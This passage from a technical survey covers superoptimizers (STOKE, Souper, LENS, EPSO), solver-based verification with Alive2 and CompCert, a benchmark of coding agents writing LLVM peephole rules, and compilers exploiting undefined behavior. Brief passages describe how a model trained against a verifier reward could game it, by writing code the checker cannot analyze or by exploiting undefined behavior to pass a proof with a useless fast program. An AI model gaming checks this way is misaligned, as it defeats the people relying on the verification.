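These are also costs rather than running times, and they include the soft penalty for errors. The loss rewards the lowest cost reached, even if the program that reached it was wrong. If the weight on wrong bits is high enough, the lowest-cost program will pass the tests, but the training objective does not require this. Training also carries over any bias toward wrong programs to later searches, so a final check is just as necessary and may reject more programs.

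### Re-evaluations at TU Delft

Two bachelor's students at Delft University of Technology tested STOKE on their own machines. In *Evaluating STOKE*, Kowalewski (2022) reran four of the original benchmarks against GCC 4.9 with full optimization and got smaller gains than the original STOKE paper had reported. Counting the 1 bits in a number took 10% to 14% less time, while SAXPY and the linked list took about the same time. The function that cycles through three values improved most, taking 51% less time.

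That last program is wrong. As printed in the thesis, its four instructions return c whatever x is, which is correct unless x equals a or c. If the inputs are random 32-bit numbers, that happens in about one test in two billion, so random tests would almost never reveal the error. An SMT solver would find it immediately, because any input with x = a is a counterexample unless b and c are equal.

Kowalewski also wrote new test programs. STOKE's version of a function with 18 nested `if` statements had about half as many instructions as GCC's but took 8% to 13% longer. A function that always returned zero kept several pointless jumps and was at least 13% slower. STOKE produced nothing for two programs with loops after about 24 hours of attempts. A routine from a traveling-salesman program passed all of STOKE's tests and then crashed.

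One new program did run faster, by at least 6%. It combines three elements of an array, chosen by three indices. Its printed code is also wrong. The last instruction copies the answer into the return register only if the lowest byte of the array's address contains an odd number of 1 bits. Otherwise the function returns the third index. Testing would miss this fault if every test used an array whose address met the odd-bit condition.

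In *Evaluating Stochastic Floating-Point Superoptimization with STOKE*, Schaap (2022) ran STOKE on floating-point code and checked its rewrites with random tests, without a proof. One function was a floating-point version of signum, Massalin's example. In all five runs, STOKE produced a version that gave the wrong answer for zero, returning 1 in four runs and −1 in the other. Random 64-bit inputs almost never include zero. These versions were not measurably faster than GCC's. For a function that sums evenly spaced numbers, STOKE's only rewrite could loop forever. Its best rewrite, of a function that searches for a root of a cubic polynomial, ran in 1.07% less time than code from GCC 12.1, but GCC's code was faster still when Schaap allowed the compiler to relax the rules of floating-point arithmetic.

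The slowdowns are weak evidence of how well STOKE performs in its intended use. Most of these programs contain loops or many branches. Schaap warns against generalizing from so few programs, and Kowalewski notes that a more experienced user might have found better settings. The *STOKE* README describes the program as a research prototype that is not expected to improve ordinary loops beyond what GCC or LLVM can do.

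The wrong results are more serious, because signum, the array function and the three-value cycle have no loops. Such results are possible because the proof is optional in the released version of STOKE. The sample configuration in the *STOKE* README uses eight tests to guide the search and another 1,016 to decide whether to accept the result. The held-out tests can catch a candidate that fits only the first eight, but they come from the same source, so inputs it rarely or never produces are likely to be missing from both sets. The chance that any of 1,016 random tests would catch the faulty three-value program is about one in two million.

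The README warns about this with an example. If no test input needs more than 32 bits, STOKE may choose an instruction that counts the 1 bits in only the lower half of a 64-bit number. The README suggests choosing better inputs or switching on the validator, which can feed its counterexamples back into the search. The example program contains a loop, so a full proof has to cover 64 passes, and proof time grows exponentially with the number of passes.

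## How Souper and Alive2 use solver proofs and counterexamples

STOKE adds the solver's counterexamples to its tests but still searches by making random changes. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) uses the counterexamples to guide the whole search. The optimizer finds a program that passes a few tests, uses a solver to find an input on which that program is wrong, adds the input to the tests and searches again. Souper, a superoptimizer for LLVM IR, finds rewrites this way. Alive2 uses a similar solver query to check rewrites from any source, including compiler developers and language models.

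### How counterexample-guided synthesis works

CEGIS grew out of a programming method called sketching. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues let a programmer write a partial program, the sketch, and a separate specification of what it should do. A synthesizer completes the sketch to meet the specification. In *Program sketching* (2012), Solar-Lezama names CEGIS as the method that fills in the missing parts.

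The completed program has to be right on every input. A solver would have to show that there exists a program that works for all inputs, and formulas that combine "there exists" with "for all" are hard to solve. CEGIS alternates between two simpler questions:

1. Which program gives the correct result on all the tests so far?
2. On which input is that program wrong?

The loop ends when no permitted program passes the tests, which means none of them is correct. It also ends when no input makes the current program fail, which proves that program correct.

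Suppose the reference program computes `(x / 2) * 2` for an unsigned 8-bit x. Integer division drops the remainder, so this rounds odd numbers down to even ones. The permitted candidates are x itself and x AND c for any constant c, where AND sets a binary digit to 1 only if it is 1 in both numbers. The search starts with one test input, 4, for which the reference returns 4.

| Tests so far | Candidate that passes them | Counterexample | Reference result | Candidate result |
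|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | x | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4, 5 | x AND 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4, 5, 2 | x AND 254 | none | | |

The candidate x AND 4 passes its two tests because it correctly returns 4 for both 4 and 5. But it keeps only one of the eight binary digits, so it returns 0 for 2 instead of 2. The last candidate, x AND 254, clears the lowest digit and keeps the others. The solver finds no counterexample, which proves the rewrite correct for all 256 inputs. The rewrite replaces a division and a multiplication with one fast operation.

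The search was a little lucky, because 32 constants pass all three tests and it could have tried x AND 6, which fails on 8. But every counterexample determines at least one more digit of c, because a candidate can fail only on an input that has a 1 where its constant has the wrong digit. Eight tests are therefore always enough to find c. For 64-bit numbers, 64 tests are enough, even though there are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs.

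*Synthesis of Loop-Free Programs* (Gulwani, Jha and colleagues, 2011) extended the method from filling gaps in a sketch to generating whole programs without loops. The user supplies a library of components, such as additions and shifts. The program can use each component at most once, so a program with two additions needs two addition components. The solver assigns each component a line number and selects its inputs from earlier values. This search becomes a superoptimizer when the specification is an existing program and the search is set to favor replacements that need less computation.

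### What counterexamples add to a test suite

Random tests would almost certainly miss the error in the signum program that uses `neg` in place of `negx`. A solver would return −2³¹, the only counterexample, on the first query. The optimizer can then reject any later candidate with the same error by running it once on that input.

This helps most when the optimizer searches hard for speed, because a more powerful search finds more of the wrong programs that pass a fixed set of tests. With CEGIS, each time the solver rejects a wrong program, its counterexample becomes a new test, so tests accumulate where the search has found gaps.

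The tests can still have gaps. In the worked example, the counterexample 5 eliminated the candidate x, but the next candidate was also wrong. Until the solver proves a candidate correct, we know only that it passes the current tests.

### Souper

*Souper* (Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues, 2017) uses an extended version of Gulwani's algorithm to look for optimizations that LLVM misses. It starts from each instruction that returns an integer and works backward through the function, collecting the instructions the value depends on. It stops at values loaded from memory or returned by other functions, and at instructions it doesn't model, such as floating-point and vector operations.

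Souper also records what the program's branches imply. For example, suppose a value is true when a equals x and a does not equal y. Souper can't find a simpler form of this expression without more information. But if the code runs only after a branch has established that x is less than y, then a can't equal both x and y, so Souper can drop the second comparison.

Souper searches roughly in order of how many new instructions a replacement needs. It first looks for a constant or a value the program already has, which needs none. It then tries one instruction, then two, and runs the CEGIS loop at each size. Some of its cost functions give more weight to slow instructions such as division. Later versions list the candidates one by one and send them to the solver in order of increasing cost.

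When the solver checks a candidate, it considers only inputs consistent with the recorded branches. Souper caches each proved rewrite so that it doesn't repeat the search the next time it compiles the same code. Compiling LLVM and its C and C++ compiler, Clang, took 88 minutes with an empty cache and 14 with a full one, compared with 13 minutes without Souper.

Compiler developers can also use Souper's results as suggestions. Sasnauskas and colleagues extracted 15,846 distinct code fragments from the Windows kernel, and Souper found more efficient versions of 935 of them, taking no more than a minute for each. Microsoft's Visual C++ compiler already performed many of these optimizations. The team chose 40 of the others that came up often, generalized them by hand, proved the general versions correct and added them to the compiler. The new rules made the kernel about 0.1% smaller.

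When Souper ran as an automatic part of LLVM, the team let it substitute only constants, since replacing a computation with a constant should nearly always help. The resulting Clang program was 4.4% smaller but about 2% slower, and the team could not explain the slowdown. On a standard set of 12 benchmark programs, five became slightly faster and seven slightly slower. Later compiler passes probably contributed by responding to the changed code. The team confirmed that some programs grew because LLVM copied different functions into their callers. Souper's proofs cover correctness but not speed, and even the rewrites that seemed most likely to help did not reliably save time.

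The proofs also depend on the solver and the program being correct. One program misbehaved after optimization because Z3, the SMT solver Souper used, returned a wrong answer. In another experiment, 92 of about 17,000 tests failed after Souper optimized LLVM and Clang. In every case the team inspected, Souper's rewrites had exposed undefined behavior in the compiler's source code, but the team could not rule out a defect in Souper.

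Souper can't optimize computations that need a model of memory, or any floating-point or vector code. Its findings are also so specific that it would have to discover the rewrite of `(x / 2) * 2` separately for 8-bit, 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, and again for every constant other than 2.

### Larger searches and solver timeouts

*Minotaur* (Liu, Mada and Regehr, 2024) extends this kind of search to vector instructions, including floating-point ones, and uses Alive2 to check its rewrites. On an Intel processor, it made the benchmarks of a library for very large numbers 7.3% faster on average, and a standard set of benchmark programs 1.5% faster.

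CEGIS can waste a lot of work when it lists candidate programs instead of using the solver to construct them, because many such searches restart after each counterexample and revisit programs they have already eliminated. *Scaling up Superoptimization* (Phothilimthana, Thakur and colleagues, 2016) presents LENS, an algorithm that applies each new test only to programs that passed all the earlier ones. LENS also builds programs from both ends, working forward from the test inputs and backward from the correct outputs until the two halves meet. It solved 20 of 22 benchmarks, compared with 11 for earlier methods of this type, and was about 11 times as fast.

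Even so, LENS could find ARM programs of more than five instructions only by working on a short stretch of the program at a time. A combined superoptimizer ran LENS alongside a random search like STOKE's and a solver-based search, and the three shared their best programs. It consistently found the best known solution to 29 of 32 benchmarks, while existing superoptimizers did so for between 9 and 16.

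GreenThumb makes the combined search available for other processors. A user describes a processor's instructions and supplies a cost model, usually a sum of latencies. *GREENTHUMB* (Phothilimthana, Thakur and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced it, lists 11 fragments of ARM code that the superoptimizer improved beyond GCC's full optimization. On a real processor, the improved fragments ran between 1.11 and 17.8 times as fast as GCC's versions. The largest gain came from replacing 11 instructions with one. The list omits fragments that the superoptimizer failed to improve, so it is weak evidence of typical gains.

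*EPSO* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies CEGIS to eBPF programs, which run inside the Linux kernel. The kernel checks every such program before loading it and rejects some correct rewrites. For example, replacing two one-byte writes with one two-byte write gives the same result, but the kernel rejects the two-byte write if its address isn't suitably aligned. EPSO therefore checks each candidate against the kernel's rules before it uses the solver to look for a proof.

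EPSO does the slow search in advance and saves the results as rules, as Bansal and Aiken's superoptimizer did. It found 795 rules and made programs 24.37% smaller on average. On six programs chosen for speed, the estimated running time fell by 6.60% on average. Zhu and colleagues estimated running time by timing each kind of instruction separately and adding up the times, because the kernel would reject most of the candidates the search produces. When they learned rules from a fifth of one benchmark collection and applied them to the rest, the rules alone achieved 56% to 87% of the gains from a full search, depending on the project.

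The solver takes up much of the time in these systems, mostly checking wrong candidates. In *PrediPrune*, Ishimwe, Kim and colleagues (2025) used Souper to generate 641,758 candidates for 6,534 code fragments, and only 8.3% were correct. They trained a small neural network to predict which candidates would fail, using features such as how many operations a candidate shares with the reference program. Souper discards the candidates predicted to fail without running the solver on them.

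At the chosen setting, the network keeps 99% of the correct candidates, but only about a tenth of the candidates it keeps are correct. It would be useless as a correctness check, but it is safe as a filter because the solver still has to prove every candidate that Souper accepts, so a wrong prediction can only lose an optimization. Combined with an earlier filter, the network reduced the total optimization time on samples from a standard benchmark suite from 654 hours to 320. The earlier filter alone took 363 hours, but Souper improved 1,087 fragments with it, compared with 963 with both filters.

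Each solver query had a 5-second limit, and each fragment had a 300-second limit. Without any filter, Souper improved 1,042 fragments and recorded 6,897 timeouts. If the timeouts each used the full 300 seconds, they account for about 575 of the 654 hours.

If the solver times out, the candidate may be correct or incorrect, and the fragment may still have a faster version. Souper rejects these undecided candidates and keeps the original code. Accepting them would favor programs that are hard to analyze.

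### Alive and Alive2

People usually write compilers' peephole rules by hand. InstCombine, the LLVM pass that contains most of its peephole rules, has more than 50,000 lines of C++ and accounts for a significant share of LLVM's reported miscompilations, according to Liao and colleagues' work on peephole optimizations. *Provably Correct Peephole Optimizations with Alive* (2015), by Lopes, Menendez and colleagues, introduced a small language for writing such rules. Each rule gives the original code, its replacement and any condition on the constants. Alive either proves the rule for a range of number sizes or returns a counterexample.

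The team translated more than 300 of LLVM's existing optimizations into Alive and found that eight were wrong. One of them replaced 0 − (x / C) with x / (−C), which is correct in ordinary arithmetic. For signed 8-bit numbers, the replacement fails when C is 1 and x is −128. The original computes 0 − (−128 / 1), and the result, 128, doesn't fit in 8 bits and wraps around to −128, which LLVM IR allows. The replacement divides −128 by −1, which overflows, and overflow in division is immediate undefined behavior. On an x86 processor, the corresponding 32-bit division crashes the program.

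Alive2 compares a complete function before and after optimization, so nobody has to translate the optimization first. It gives both versions the same unknown inputs and turns each into formulas for its result, its effect on memory and the conditions under which its behavior is undefined. The solver then searches for an input on which the optimized version does not refine the original.

The input above is one counterexample to the faulty division rule, because only the replacement has immediate undefined behavior on it. Another is when C and x are both −128. Then −C also wraps round to −128, so the original returns −1 and the replacement returns 1.

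LLVM IR also has an indeterminate value called undef, which can differ each time the program uses it. If x is undef, `x * 2` is always even, but `x + x` can be odd because the two uses of x may have different values. Replacing the multiplication with the addition is therefore not a refinement. When the original can return several results, the solver has to find a result of the replacement that differs from every result the original could return. These queries again combine "there exists" with "for all", which makes them slower to solve.

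Lopes, Lee and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own unit tests and found 47 new bugs, 28 of which LLVM's developers had fixed by the time the paper appeared. Experts had written and reviewed the faulty optimizations, and compilers had been applying them to real programs. The unit tests mostly compare the compiler's output with expected text, so they can't reveal an error that the expected text also contains. The work also led to eight corrections to the manual that defines LLVM IR.

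Alive2 avoids false alarms where it can, so a counterexample is strong evidence of a bug. If it finds none, that proves the optimization correct only up to Alive2's limit on loop iterations.

### Language models that write peephole rules

Turning one of Souper's specific findings into a general rule is difficult, and language models have become good at it. Liao and colleagues give this example, where ⊕ compares two numbers digit by digit and gives 1 where they differ:

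> ((x ⊕ 173) AND 94) ⊕ 57 becomes (x AND 94) ⊕ 53

The general rule replaces 173, 94, 57 and 53 with C₁, C₂, C₃ and C₄. It holds for any C₁, C₂ and C₃, as long as C₄ = (C₁ AND C₂) ⊕ C₃. In the example, 173 AND 94 is 12, and 12 ⊕ 57 is 53.

Their system, LPG, has a language model replace constants with symbols, simplify the pattern, relax its conditions and extend it to other number sizes. Alive2 checks whether each proposed rule is correct, a processor simulator checks whether it saves time, and the model gets the results as feedback. LPG generalized 90 of 102 optimizations. Of the 81 that involved only integers, it generalized 74, while Hydra, a system built on Souper that searches without a language model, generalized 35. LPG generalized one optimization that an LLVM maintainer had not known how to generalize, and a maintainer acknowledged that the resulting rule was correct and general.

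A rule still has to become working compiler code. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could write that code, using PeepholeBench, 19 tasks taken from real changes to InstCombine. Each agent received the original report of a missed optimization and had to modify LLVM. The team changed details of LLVM's 270 relevant test cases, such as constants and number sizes, to produce 18,673 new ones. They used Alive2 to check correctness and LLVM's processor simulator to predict speed.

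Each agent tried every task three times. This table gives the percentage of attempts that met each standard on all of a task's cases:

| Model | Passed LLVM's tests | Correct and no slower than the input | Also no slower than the human patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25% | 68% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% | 47% | 28% |
| GPT 5.4 | 19% | 63% | 23% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 18% | 54% | 19% |

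Nineteen tasks are too few to rank these models reliably, and newer models have since replaced them. The middle column also overstates the agents' performance, because code that a patch leaves unchanged normally counts as correct and no slower. Sonnet 4.6 made no incorrect rewrites, but on 14 of the 19 tasks it left some code unchanged that the human patch improved. The other models made incorrect rewrites on four to seven tasks each.

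The most common failure was an overly narrow rule. In one task, the reported case was that the lowest bit of 4 shifted right by x places is 1 only when x is 2. The human developer wrote a rule for every power of two and for another family of constants, while an agent's patch covered only the powers of two. Incorrect rules often ignored a condition. For example, signed and unsigned "less than" comparisons agree only if both numbers have the same sign, so a patch that swaps one for the other without checking the signs changes the result of comparing −1 with 1.

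LLVM's tests also rejected some good patches. On one task, agents produced code that was correct and faster than the expected output, but the tests rejected it because its text didn't match that output. Xu and colleagues submitted a change to LLVM based on that result, and LLVM's developers accepted it. The human patches had no incorrect rewrites in these cases, though on nine tasks they made some code slower.

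All these rates exclude cases that Alive2 could not decide, except those where the simulator predicted a slowdown. Xu and colleagues also dropped tasks where more than 10% of cases were undecided. Excluding undecided cases is reasonable for a benchmark that agents don't train on. It would be riskier if Alive2's verdict were part of a training reward, because a model could avoid a penalty for wrong code by writing code that Alive2 can't analyze.

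## How GCC and Clang gain speed from undefined behavior

Alive2 accepts a candidate that matches the reference program wherever the reference's behavior is defined. GCC and Clang, the two main open-source C compilers, make heavy use of the freedom to change what a program does when its behavior is undefined. They assume that a program never runs into undefined behavior, and they delete or simplify code on that basis. This sometimes removes a safety check that the programmer meant to keep, even though the optimizer has met its specification.

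The assumption can make code faster. This loop fills an array:

```c
for (int i = 0; i <= n; ++i)
    a[i] = 42;
```

On a 64-bit processor, addresses have 64 bits but an `int` usually has 32, so the program has to convert `i` on every pass. A 64-bit counter would avoid the conversion, but it would behave differently if `i` overflowed and wrapped round to a negative number. Because signed overflow is undefined, the compiler may ignore that case and use the wider counter. Popescu and Lopes (2025) report in *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization* that this makes the loop up to 40% faster on some processors.

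### An overflow check that the compiler deletes

Suppose a programmer wants to reject any signed 32-bit x that is too large to add 100 to:

```c
if (x + 100 < x)
    return ERROR;
```

On ordinary hardware, this works without optimization. If x is 2,147,483,600, the sum wraps round to −2,147,483,596, which is less than x, so the function returns an error. An optimizing compiler reasons differently:

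1. Signed overflow is undefined, so x + 100 can be assumed not to overflow.
2. Without overflow, x + 100 is always greater than x.
3. The condition is therefore always false, and the `return` never runs.
4. Both lines can go.

The result is a valid refinement. The condition was already false for all but the 100 largest values of x, and C places no requirement on the program for those 100, so a solver would find no counterexample. However, the programmer wrote the check only to catch those 100 values. A safe version is `x > INT_MAX - 100`, where `INT_MAX` is the largest `int`. This version never overflows, so the compiler must preserve its result.

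In *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013) tested this check and five similar ones on 12 C compilers. Eight compilers deleted this check, and all 12, including a GCC version from 2001, deleted at least one of the six. Turning optimization off was not a reliable defense, because a few compilers deleted checks even at their lowest setting.

### The null check in Linux's TUN driver

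In 2009, a function in TUN, Linux's driver for virtual network devices, contained these lines:

```c
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;
```

The first line reads a field of the object that `tun` points to, and the `if` then checks whether `tun` is null (points to no object). The check should have come first. Because reading through a null pointer is undefined, GCC assumed that `tun` could not be null after the first line and deleted the check.

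A null pointer holds address zero, which the kernel normally makes inaccessible, so with a null `tun` the first line would usually just crash the current process. But an attacker who made memory available at address zero could get past that line. The check would then have stopped the function. Without it, the function went on to write to an address that depended on `tun`, and the attacker could exploit that write.

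According to the vulnerability database Vulners, this flaw, CVE-2009-1897, let local users gain privileges on Linux 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1. The flaw affects only kernels built without GCC's option `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks`. Brad Spengler, a security researcher, argued that the missing option deserved its own CVE number. In reply, Todd Sabin (2009) asked why GCC did not at least warn when it found a useless null check.

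### How STACK finds such code

Wang and colleagues built a checker, STACK, to find code that disappears in this way. They call code unstable if a compiler may change it under C's rules but not under a stricter version of C, in which arithmetic wraps round and a null pointer simply refers to address zero. For a statement and an input x, let R(x) mean that the program reaches the statement, and let D(x) mean that nothing in the program triggers undefined behavior on x. STACK uses a solver to sort statements:

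> ordinary dead code: no x satisfies R(x)
>
> unstable code: some x satisfies R(x), but none satisfies both R(x) and D(x)

In the TUN driver, the program reaches `return POLLERR` only if `tun` is null, and it avoids undefined behavior only if `tun` is not null. Either condition can hold, but not both, so STACK reports the statement. STACK also tries to replace conditions with true or false, and to cancel terms that appear on both sides of a comparison.

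STACK handles large programs by examining one function at a time and considering only the undefined behavior in code that must run before the statement being checked. It took about an hour to analyze the Linux kernel, and the solver timed out on 0.04% of about three million queries. STACK found seven of ten known examples from real systems. It missed one because of these shortcuts. The other two involved uninitialized variables and memory accessed through a pointer of the wrong type, which the team had chosen not to cover.

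Between July 2012 and March 2013, the team ran STACK on systems such as the Linux kernel, the Postgres database and the Python interpreter. Developers confirmed and fixed 160 new bugs, 32 of them in the kernel. The team also ran STACK on the 8,575 packages in a release of Debian Linux that contained C or C++ code, and it reported unstable code in 3,471 of them, or 40%. That figure doesn't measure how many packages an attacker could exploit. All 11 reports for Kerberos, an authentication system, were real bugs. Of the 68 for Postgres, four were harmless redundant code and 26 were checks that none of the 12 compilers had deleted yet.

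One Postgres bug shows how hard the rules on undefined behavior are to follow. Dividing −2⁶³ by −1 overflows a signed 64-bit integer. Postgres did the division first and checked for overflow afterward, so on 64-bit x86 processors a database query could crash the server. Wang and colleagues proposed testing for those two values before dividing. The Postgres developers preferred to detect −2⁶³ by checking whether a nonzero number and its negative have the same sign. That happens only if the negation overflows, which is also undefined, so a compiler may remove the new check too.

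### The SPEC loop that never ended

SPEC CPU 2006 is a collection of programs for measuring the speed of processors and compilers. One of them, the video encoder 464.h264ref, adds up the absolute values of the 16 numbers in an array d:

```c
for (dd = d[k=0]; k < 16; dd = d[++k])
    satd += (dd < 0 ? -dd : dd);
```

The array's elements are d[0] to d[15]. After adding the last one, the loop increases k to 16 and reads d[16] before it tests whether k is less than 16. The loop never uses that value, so the program gave correct results for years. In April 2012, a development version of GCC 4.8 made the loop infinite. As Alexander Monakov (2012) explained, the code reads d[k], which is allowed only if k is less than 16, so the compiler can treat the test k < 16, the loop's only exit, as always true.

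A user objected on GCC's bug tracker that the compiler should warn about code that reads one element past the end of an array, or leave it unoptimized, rather than silently produce an infinite loop. Jakub Jelinek, a GCC developer, replied by citing the clause of the C standard that forbids such reads. SPEC declined to supply corrected source code.

Richard Biener's *Add -fno-aggressive-loop-optimizations* (2013) then gave users an option to switch off the new analysis. With that option, 464.h264ref and another SPEC program, 416.gamess, ran properly again. On PowerPC processors, where the analysis had broken both programs, another developer saw no difference in the suite's speed beyond noise. Before the release, the developers also changed GCC to warn about some simple loops of this kind instead of exploiting them. A developer who signs as PMM (2013) noted that the released GCC 4.8.0 no longer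 broke the SPEC loop.

### Contradictory rules for undef and poison

LLVM's designers decide for themselves what is undefined in LLVM IR. For results they don't want to specify, the IR has undef, which can take a different value at each use, and poison, which makes the result of most calculations that use it poison too.

Undef alone would not permit some useful optimizations, such as replacing `a + b > a` with `b > 0`. When a is the largest 32-bit integer and b is 1, the sum overflows. If the sum is undef, it can be any 32-bit integer, but none is greater than a, so the original comparison must be false, while the replacement returns true. If the sum is poison, the comparison is also poison, so the replacement may return anything.

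That leaves the question of what happens when a program uses poison to decide which way to branch. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Taming Undefined Behavior in LLVM*, found that two standard optimizations needed opposite answers:

- Loop unswitching moves a test out of a loop. If a condition c never changes, the compiler tests it once beforehand and then runs one of two versions of the loop. But if the loop would have run zero times, the original program never tested c. When c is poison, the change is correct only if branching on poison is harmless, an arbitrary choice between two paths.
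- Global value numbering replaces a value with another that is known to be equal. In code that runs only if x + 1 equals y, it can use y instead of x + 1. Suppose that y is poison and that branching on poison is an arbitrary choice. The original program could then enter this code and use an ordinary number, where the new version uses poison. The change is correct only if branching on poison is immediate undefined behavior.

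LLVM performed both optimizations. Proving each one correct would not have kept the compiler from breaking programs, because the two proofs would have assumed different rules. Lee and colleagues proposed making a branch on poison immediate undefined behavior and added an instruction, `freeze`, that turns poison into an arbitrary but fixed ordinary value. Loop unswitching can freeze c before testing it, which makes the early test safe. The change did not slow down compilation or the compiled programs, and LLVM later adopted `freeze`.

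### How much speed the assumptions gain

Compiler developers widely believed that undefined behavior was important for speed, but nobody had measured its effect on a large scale. Popescu and Lopes modified Clang and LLVM so that they could switch off 18 kinds of assumption about undefined behavior, individually or all at once. They compiled 24 programs totaling 7.3 million lines of code, including databases, video encoders and cryptography libraries. They ran 129 performance tests on Intel, AMD and ARM servers and treated differences of up to 2% as noise.

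Popescu and Lopes describe the overall gains from undefined behavior as minimal. Switching off all the assumptions together gave the worst results. The effects were smaller on Intel and AMD processors than on ARM, because the Intel and AMD processors can often execute a few extra instructions without taking longer. With link-time optimization, in which the compiler optimizes a program's files together, the ARM programs became faster on average.

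Some individual programs changed more. Popescu and Lopes examined 12 cases in detail, including these:

| Assumption switched off | Program | Change in speed | How to recover the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method's object is at a valid address | simdjson, a data parser | −13% | link-time optimization |
| Pointers into different objects never overlap | espeak, a speech synthesizer | −4.2% | moderate changes to LLVM |
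| A null pointer is never valid | pbzip2, a compression tool | −3.2% | moderate changes to LLVM |
| Conditions that the programmer promises always hold | simdjson | −4% | no practical way |
| Data is aligned in memory | SQLite, a database | −3% | no practical way |
| Division never overflows or divides by zero | jpegxl, an image library | +7% | not needed |

The 13% loss in simdjson occurred because the compiler could no longer move a memory read out of a loop. jpegxl gained speed only because the extra division checks happened to shift a frequently executed loop to a position in memory where the processor ran it faster. Defining signed overflow as wrapping around caused none of the 12 cases. However, switching off the arithmetic assumptions as a group slowed one video encoder on every platform except ARM with link-time optimization.

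These results come from one compiler, and Popescu and Lopes warn that they may have missed some assumptions. Scientific programs may gain more. Popescu and Lopes cite studies suggesting that perfect information of this kind could speed up such programs by up to 20%. For ordinary software, though, a 40% speedup on one loop is weak evidence of how much faster the whole program will run.

### Compiler writers and systems programmers

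Compiler writers treat the language standard as a contract, so they consider a program that breaks it faulty even if it used to work. They also argue on practical grounds that a compiler can't easily tell a deliberate check from a leftover one. Programmers often reuse a macro that checks a pointer for null, even where the program has already used that pointer, and they would want the compiler to delete the repeated check. GNU's *Optimizations That Break Wraparound Arithmetic* similarly argues that hardly any loop code depends on wraparound and that the loop optimizations are almost always useful.

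Warnings would help, but they are hard to get right. Jelinek (2013) explained in *Warn when undefined behavior implies smaller iteration count* that GCC's loop warning covers only the easy cases and that what surprises people about undefined behavior varies a lot.

Systems programmers want their code to behave the same after a compiler upgrade. PMM complained of GCC's "adversarial optimisation", in which a newer version silently breaks a working program. Many of them use options that define behavior the C standard leaves undefined. With `-fwrapv`, signed addition, subtraction and multiplication wrap around on overflow, so the compiler has to keep the check `x + 100 < x`. But Wang and colleagues found that GCC had no option covering oversized shifts or division, and that other compilers did not always support the same options. Biener also warned that his loop option gave no guarantees, since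 GCC might still optimize the same faulty code in another unexpected way.

Wang and colleagues blame both programmers and compiler writers. They want programmers to avoid undefined behavior, but also suggest that a compiler could turn `x + 100 < x` into a fast test of the processor's overflow flag. The measurements by Popescu and Lopes strengthen the programmers' case, at least for wraparound, because most programs would lose little speed from it.

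### What a proof leaves open to a speed reward

A proof of refinement covers only what the specification requires, so an optimizer that must supply one can still increase its speed reward by deleting whatever matters only when behavior is undefined. The SPEC loop is an extreme case because every call that reaches it reads d[16], so C places no requirement on the result. For those calls, a function that returned 0 immediately would be a valid refinement and far faster than the real one. The same worthless program wins when only speed is scored, but here it could also be soundly proved a refinement.

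Tests can catch some of these candidates. Without optimization, the check `x + 100 < x` is true for the largest integer, so a version that always returns false fails a test on that input, even though a proof accepts it. This could not happen in Massalin's setting, where every input had a defined result. But the same kind of test would also reject the harmless rewrite of `(x * 2) / 2` to `x`, so whoever designs the correctness gate has to decide whether optimized code must preserve wrapped results.

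If they are, the specification should include them. Under `-fwrapv`, Clang no longer marks signed additions as free of overflow when it produces LLVM IR. A solver that compares the two versions of the check then returns the largest integer as a counterexample. Memory errors are harder to give defined behavior, because checking every access would mean carrying each object's bounds along with its pointer, which adds considerable overhead. It is more practical to find and fix undefined behavior in the reference program before searching for faster versions. Popescu and Lopes added a mode to Alive2 that detects undefined behavior a compiler could have guarded against, such as division by zero. It revealed several cases that their own switches had missed, as well as bugs in the benchmark programs.

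## CompCert, egg and other optimizers limited to meaning-preserving steps

STOKE and Souper generate candidates freely and then check them. An optimizer can instead take only steps that preserve a program's meaning. Any sequence of such steps also preserves it, so the search can optimize for speed without a check on every candidate. Denali's axioms worked this way, as do ordinary compilers, though most compilers depend on their developers to get each step right.

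### What CompCert proves and what it trusts

Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, presents CompCert, a C compiler whose correctness proof a computer has checked. He and his collaborators wrote most of it in Coq, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. CompCert translates a large subset of C into PowerPC assembly code in 14 passes. Each pass has its own proof, and together the proofs give a theorem about the whole translation:

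> if CompCert successfully compiles a program that never goes wrong, the compiled code behaves exactly as the source program does

A program goes wrong if it performs an undefined operation, such as reading outside an array. A program's behavior consists of whether it stops and which input and output operations it performs, but not its running time. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy CompCert's correctness theorem.

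CompCert gives signed overflow a definite result, although the C standard does not. Its correctness theorem therefore requires it to preserve the overflow check `x + 100 < x`, which GCC may delete. Reading through a null pointer still counts as going wrong, so the theorem does not protect the null check in Linux's TUN driver.

CompCert also contains some code that nobody has proved correct, such as the heuristic that assigns variables to registers. A processor has few registers, so variables have to share them, and two variables can share one only if the program never needs both values at once. A small checker, which has been proved correct, looks for conflicts in the heuristic's assignments and stops the compilation if it finds one. Proving the checker gives as strong a guarantee as proving the heuristic would, and it was easier.

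Leroy lists four things that users still have to trust:

- the formal definitions of the C subset and of PowerPC assembly code
- the parser, assembler and linker
- the tools that turn the Coq code into a program that runs
- Coq itself

CompCert took 42,000 lines of Coq and about three person-years. On Leroy's benchmarks, the code CompCert generated was more than twice as fast as unoptimized code from GCC 4.0.1, but 7% slower than GCC's code at the first optimization level and 12% slower than at the second. The benchmark set was small, and Leroy had to assemble it because the standard suites used C features that CompCert lacked. By 2017 CompCert was on sale for safety-critical software (Schommer, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2017, *Closing the Gap*).

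### Random tests of ordinary compilers and CompCert

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The programs avoid undefined behavior, so each has only one correct result. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their output. If one compiler's version gave different output from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong.

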